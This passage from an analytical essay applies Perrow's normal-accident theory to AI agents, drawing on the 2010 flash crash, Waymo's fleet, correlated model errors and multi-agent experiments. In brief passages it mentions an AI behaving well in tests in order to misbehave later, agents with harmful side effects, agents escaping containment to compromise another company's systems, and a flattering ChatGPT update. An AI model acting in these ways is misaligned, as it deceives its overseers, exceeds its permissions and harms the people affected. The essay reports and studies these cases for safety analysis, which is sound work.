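The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised the text to refer to incoherence in errors. But they stood by the finding about longer reasoning, which they considered very robust, and by the weaker claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors consistent.

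The critics are right about the word, and right that the experiments say little about an AI far more capable than people. An AI that behaved well in tests in order to misbehave later would also show hardly any bias in them. But one commenter went too far in arguing that the main result is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. Harder tasks could instead produce the *same* mistake every time, as a trick question does when it fools a whole class. The difference between longer and shorter answers to the same question is also evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the result.

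The inference to industrial accidents is weaker, because the accidents Perrow studied came from unexpected interactions between parts of a system, while these experiments tested one model at a time on tasks with known answers. The experiments support the more modest claim that a model that usually does a long task correctly may occasionally do something quite different.

If the copies of an agent make random errors independently, their owner can measure the error rate and plan for it, as insurers do with house fires, whereas a consistent flaw could affect every copy at once. But an owner who knows how often the agents will fail still doesn't know what they will do when they fail. An erratic agent with access to a pharmacy's orders might send too much medicine or cancel every delivery in the city.

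### Effects that nobody counts

Bias and variance in these experiments both measure distance from a target, so they do not capture side effects. An agent has zero error if it repairs a program and passes every test, even if it also deletes a colleague's notes. Time horizons have the same limitation, because an agent gets credit for finishing the task whatever else it does.

No test yet measures what share of an agent's important effects it failed to foresee. That share is the closest match to u in the formula for unforeseen harm, and without measuring it, nobody can tell whether AI agents are getting better or worse at foreseeing the effects of their actions.

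Researchers could run such a test, at least on a small scale, by asking an agent to list the important effects of a plan before carrying it out and having someone else record what happened. Suppose the agent lists 20 effects and 18 of them occur, but the observers find 30 important effects in all. The agent's predictions were 90% accurate, yet it missed 12 of the 30 effects, or 40%. Forecasting contests measure something like the accuracy of the predictions, but the thesis depends on the share of important effects that the agent missed.

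In a closed computer system, observers could record every file change and outgoing message. They would still have to decide which changes mattered and whether the agent had failed to foresee an effect or had merely left it off its list. If they repeated the test with each new generation of models, they could compare the share of effects that agents missed with the growth in time horizons. The incompetence gap gives some reason to doubt that this share would fall fast enough to offset that growth.

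The test would be least useful for the largest harms, because a closed system contains only what its designers put into it.

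## AI agents inside complex, tightly coupled systems

Tests of one agent at a time don't show what happens when companies connect agents to each other and to systems that people depend on. Perrow's variables, complexity and coupling, help explain what can go wrong.

Suppose a hospital has one agent that buys medicine, one that schedules operations and one that cuts costs. The buying agent delays an order for a sedative because it will be cheaper next week. Stocks run low, so the scheduling agent postpones some operations. That leaves operating rooms empty, so the cost agent cancels the temporary nurses. Each step is reasonable, but nobody planned for the price of a sedative to affect the number of nurses. Agents could complete this chain in a minute, whereas people would have taken days, and one of them might have phoned the ward to check.

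Agents could also make the hospital safer. An agent that read every order and schedule might notice the chain before the nurses were gone. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) proposes using agents roughly this way. At Three Mile Island, where the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind, an agent could have read every instrument as it changed. Agents could also isolate faults quickly, for instance by disconnecting a failing server within seconds.

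But an agent able to disconnect or delete things can also cause accidents, just as Perrow warned that safety devices could. Ordinary automation, not AI, caused an accident of this kind at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025. By Amazon's account, the company ran several copies of a program that kept a database's internet addresses up to date, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy ran late and replaced the current addresses with an old list. Another copy, which was deleting out-of-date lists, then deleted that one. This left the database with no address, and many websites and apps stopped working.

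### Early applications of Perrow's theory

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. People cannot easily see why a model does what it does, and it may act too quickly for a supervisor to stop it. He also warned that operators may not recognize near misses, and so would lose the warnings that other industries learn from. He expected less danger where people carry out an AI's decisions slowly, as in criminal sentencing, and the most danger on battlefields, where opposing systems might start a "flash war". His remedies included slowing AI down outside its intended environment, using a variety of designs, and perhaps training AI monitors to recognize signs of failure, though he described these ideas as largely speculative.

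Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products passed one model's output to another. They expected future AI to join nuclear plants in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant of Perrow's chart. They also added two variables, availability (far more people can run a language model than can build a reactor) and incompleteness (a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy). They suggested that if somebody connected a language model to a self-driving car, a screen asking the user to confirm each operation would keep the coupling loose.

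Both papers were right that coupling would increase, since agents now routinely operate other software and give work to other agents. But neither paper measured complexity or coupling, and both count a model's opacity as complexity. Nobody fully understands a large language model, yet a spam filter built on one is a simple system if all it can do is move messages to a folder. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Perrow would not have called this a normal accident, because it resulted from one wrong translation and a failure to check it.

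Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also use Perrow's vocabulary, but their main argument is almost the opposite of his. They argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island and did not act on them. One of their AI examples is a program that estimated how much care patients needed from how much their care had cost. Less money had gone to Black patients than to other patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs. This serious design mistake did not require any unexpected interaction between parts. Kroll and colleagues are more convincing when they extend Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI, since a good benchmark score describes only one component.

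*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* usefully requires such arguments to support each step from a local failure to a catastrophe separately. After one accident among automated systems, investigators could reconstruct the steps almost to the second.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American stock prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary. Much of it concerns the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The crash went roughly as follows:

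1. Prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 in the afternoon, standing offers to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first batch. At 2:41 they began selling, because they normally hold few contracts.
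4. Their selling increased the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster.
5. Other buyers were scarce, and the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.
6. Some traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching stocks, which spread the fall to the stock market.
7. Many stock traders' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. With those buyers gone, some orders met only placeholder prices, and a few well-known shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000.

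At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and most stocks were back to sensible prices by three o'clock. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund's program sold more when trading was heavy, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. Under its 9% rule, 27,000 trades would allow about 2,400 more sales, although the traders had kept only 200 contracts. Within the previous year, the fund company had made a sale of similar size using both people and programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

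Each stock trading firm also had good reason to pause, since the strange prices might have come from faulty data. But when many firms paused at once, they removed buyers the market needed. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped all E-Mini trading, including by sellers. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler said at the agency's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2010) that this pause was an algorithm too, and asked whether an earlier one would have been better.

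Regulators soon introduced more trading pauses. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. On August 24, 2015, a later version of the rule halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to work out what some funds were worth because trading in them and in the stocks they held kept stopping.

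The crash had other causes besides the interaction of legitimate programs. The exchange's owner pointed out that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of E-Mini trading while it was selling. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had tried to push prices down on the day of the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Some of the apparent selling pressure was therefore fraudulent, but shares would not have sold for a penny if other programs had not reacted as they did.

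The flash crash is a better example of a normal accident than most of the disasters people cite. Several ordinary programs together did something none of their owners had intended, faster than people could respond. The crash did relatively little lasting damage because exchanges can cancel trades.

### Waymo's shared mistakes

Driverless cars are AI agents whose mistakes can cause harm that can't be undone. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a person at the wheel, up to June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026.

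On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

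Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others probably will too, whereas a second human driver may read it correctly. No car has to affect another for this to happen, unlike in the flash crash, where each program's sales changed what the next program did. The freeway closure is therefore closer to what Downer called an epistemic accident, in which every aircraft built on one false belief has the same weakness.

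Self-driving cars can have fewer ordinary accidents than human drivers and still have more correlated ones. Suppose human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, close to the figure in Waymo's earlier comparisons. Over 270 million miles, they would have had about 1,080, and Waymo's cars would have had about 190. A shared fault would have had to cause nearly 900 injury crashes to cancel that benefit, and nothing close to that has happened. But an average over past miles is weak evidence about a fault that has not yet appeared. It also tells us less about freeways than about other roads, because Waymo only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

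A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how coupling can add to the problem. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. By Waymo's account, so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. This precaution is sensible for one car and resembles the confirmation screen that Bianchi and colleagues recommended, but it provides slack only if there are enough workers to answer when every car sends a request.

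Identical cars have advantages too. California could remove all of Waymo's cars from its freeways at once, which would be impossible with a million careless drivers, and one good repair can fix the whole fleet. But of the two safety recalls Waymo had issued by the end of November, one had no fix yet, according to the car news site Carscoops.

### Different companies, similar errors

Maas's advice on variety suggests using models from several companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar errors. Its measure of similarity allowed for the fact that accurate models often agree because they are right. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

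*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. But errors can also correlate because outcomes are unpredictable. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors will have a correlation of 1 even though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones.

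Shared errors can make a group worse even as its members improve. Suppose three AI reviewers vote on whether a design is safe. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose each is wrong only 5% of the time, but four of those five percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share. The majority is then wrong about 4% of the time, even though each reviewer makes half as many errors as before. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a decision rule may look best to each organization using it and still leave society worse off when they all use it.

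### How a good record can weaken safeguards

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. People departed from a safety standard, nothing terrible followed, and they gradually came to regard the departure as normal.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. The companies are under pressure to release models quickly and may treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide. The companies also largely set and run their own tests, which Barkett and colleagues compare to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and the aircraft's software could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft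 crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because they were well documented, and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. This was a serious failure, but to count it as normalization, we would need evidence that people had gradually grown used to weaker containment.

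An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a clearer example of people giving a warning too little weight. The new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that the company released the update anyway because the measurements and users' reactions looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days. A single release cannot show the gradual decline in standards that is also part of the pattern.

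### Experiments with groups of agents

Some failures require more than one agent, because they depend on what agents pass to each other or compete for. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an electricity market in which trading agents copy each other and make prices unstable. The paper's scenarios are invented, so they help identify dangers but not estimate how likely those dangers are.

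*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured how an error spreads through a group of AI agents. The researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked what fraction of the agents adopted it. When agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. With more connections, an agent may hear the same error from several others and become more likely to accept it. For example, if each of three neighbors independently has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. This kind of spread is close to Perrow's idea of coupling.

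Agents competing for a scarce resource can fail in a different way, by overloading it. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had groups of seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station. In the most elaborate groups, the models differed from one another, adjusted their behavior according to the results, and formed factions. These groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time when it had room for only one agent, but almost never when it had room for more than about half of them.

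Johnson compared the models with agents that in effect flipped weighted coins. The resource had room for one of the seven agents, so each coin flipper tried to use it one time in seven, which overloads it only about 26% of the time. But Johnson gave the coin flippers exactly the right rate, which favors them in the comparison. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and the groups differed mainly in variety and adaptation, which is not what most people mean by intelligence. Johnson also mentions an experiment in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game, which supports the paper's title more directly.

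*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in games where they could help their group or exploit it, and let the more successful attitude spread. In groups of 64, selfishness took over and results were poor. Groups of four did better in some games, probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative agents and then does very well. If half of all agents are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative by chance, but practically no group of 64 will be.

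Other failures come from the way a group divides its work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes estimates that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. Some of this growth is simple arithmetic. If four agents each have a 5% chance of error and the result needs all four parts to be right, the group fails 18.5% of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to about 5%. This calculation involves none of the unexpected interactions that Perrow's theory concerns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no statistically detectable link between error amplification and performance in its main analysis, but it did find that doubling the number of agents multiplied their exchanges by about 3.3, which leaves people with much more to monitor.

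Looser coupling can contain some faults. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post findings to a shared store, and none has to wait for another. Seven working agents scored 19.4% on a task whether or not the researchers added an eighth that always failed. However, the failing agent posted nothing, which made its fault easier to contain than convincing mistakes would be.

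### Competent agents and unpredictable groups

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested whether a failing group needs better agents or better rules for sharing information. In one task, 16 clues together identified the right answer among 12 options, but each agent saw only a few of the clues. The group's accuracy was 100% when all the clues reached the final decision maker, and as low as 26% when some did not. With the same number of attempts, small models with good sharing rules beat a much larger model without them by 58 percentage points.

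In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Small models that checked each report against the original record beat the larger model by 68 points. But the rules stopped helping when the checks were uninformative or when a stronger model could do the same sorting alone. Han designed the tasks to produce these failures, so the results show that better agents can be the wrong remedy, but not how often they are.

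More capable agents may also influence each other more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected hardly any errors, whereas small models stayed more independent. It suggests that large models give more persuasive reasons. Quick agreement makes a group easier to predict if the first agent is right, but makes an early mistake harder to correct.

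Greater competence therefore has different effects in different conditions:

| Condition | Likely effect of more competent agents |
|---|---|
| Most failures start with one agent's mistake, and errors are independent | The whole becomes more predictable |
| Agents share blind spots | Fewer failures, but many agents fail together |
| Vital information never reaches the agent that decides | Little improvement |
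| Agents adapt to each other while competing for something scarce | The whole may become less predictable |
| The resource is plentiful | Adaptation can make overloads rare |

More than one condition can apply to the same system. In the flash crash, a more competent selling program might have detected that high-frequency traders were trading the same contracts among themselves, and slowed its selling. But more competent buyers might have left the market even sooner.

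Owners will probably also give more competent agents more access and fewer approval steps, which tightens the coupling and adds interactions.

Some safeguards work however competent the agents are. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers at almost the same time, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company then introduced staged releases, which reach a small group of computers first. The operator of a fleet of cars or agents can also stage its updates, so that a mistake in the new version appears while most of the fleet still runs the old one.
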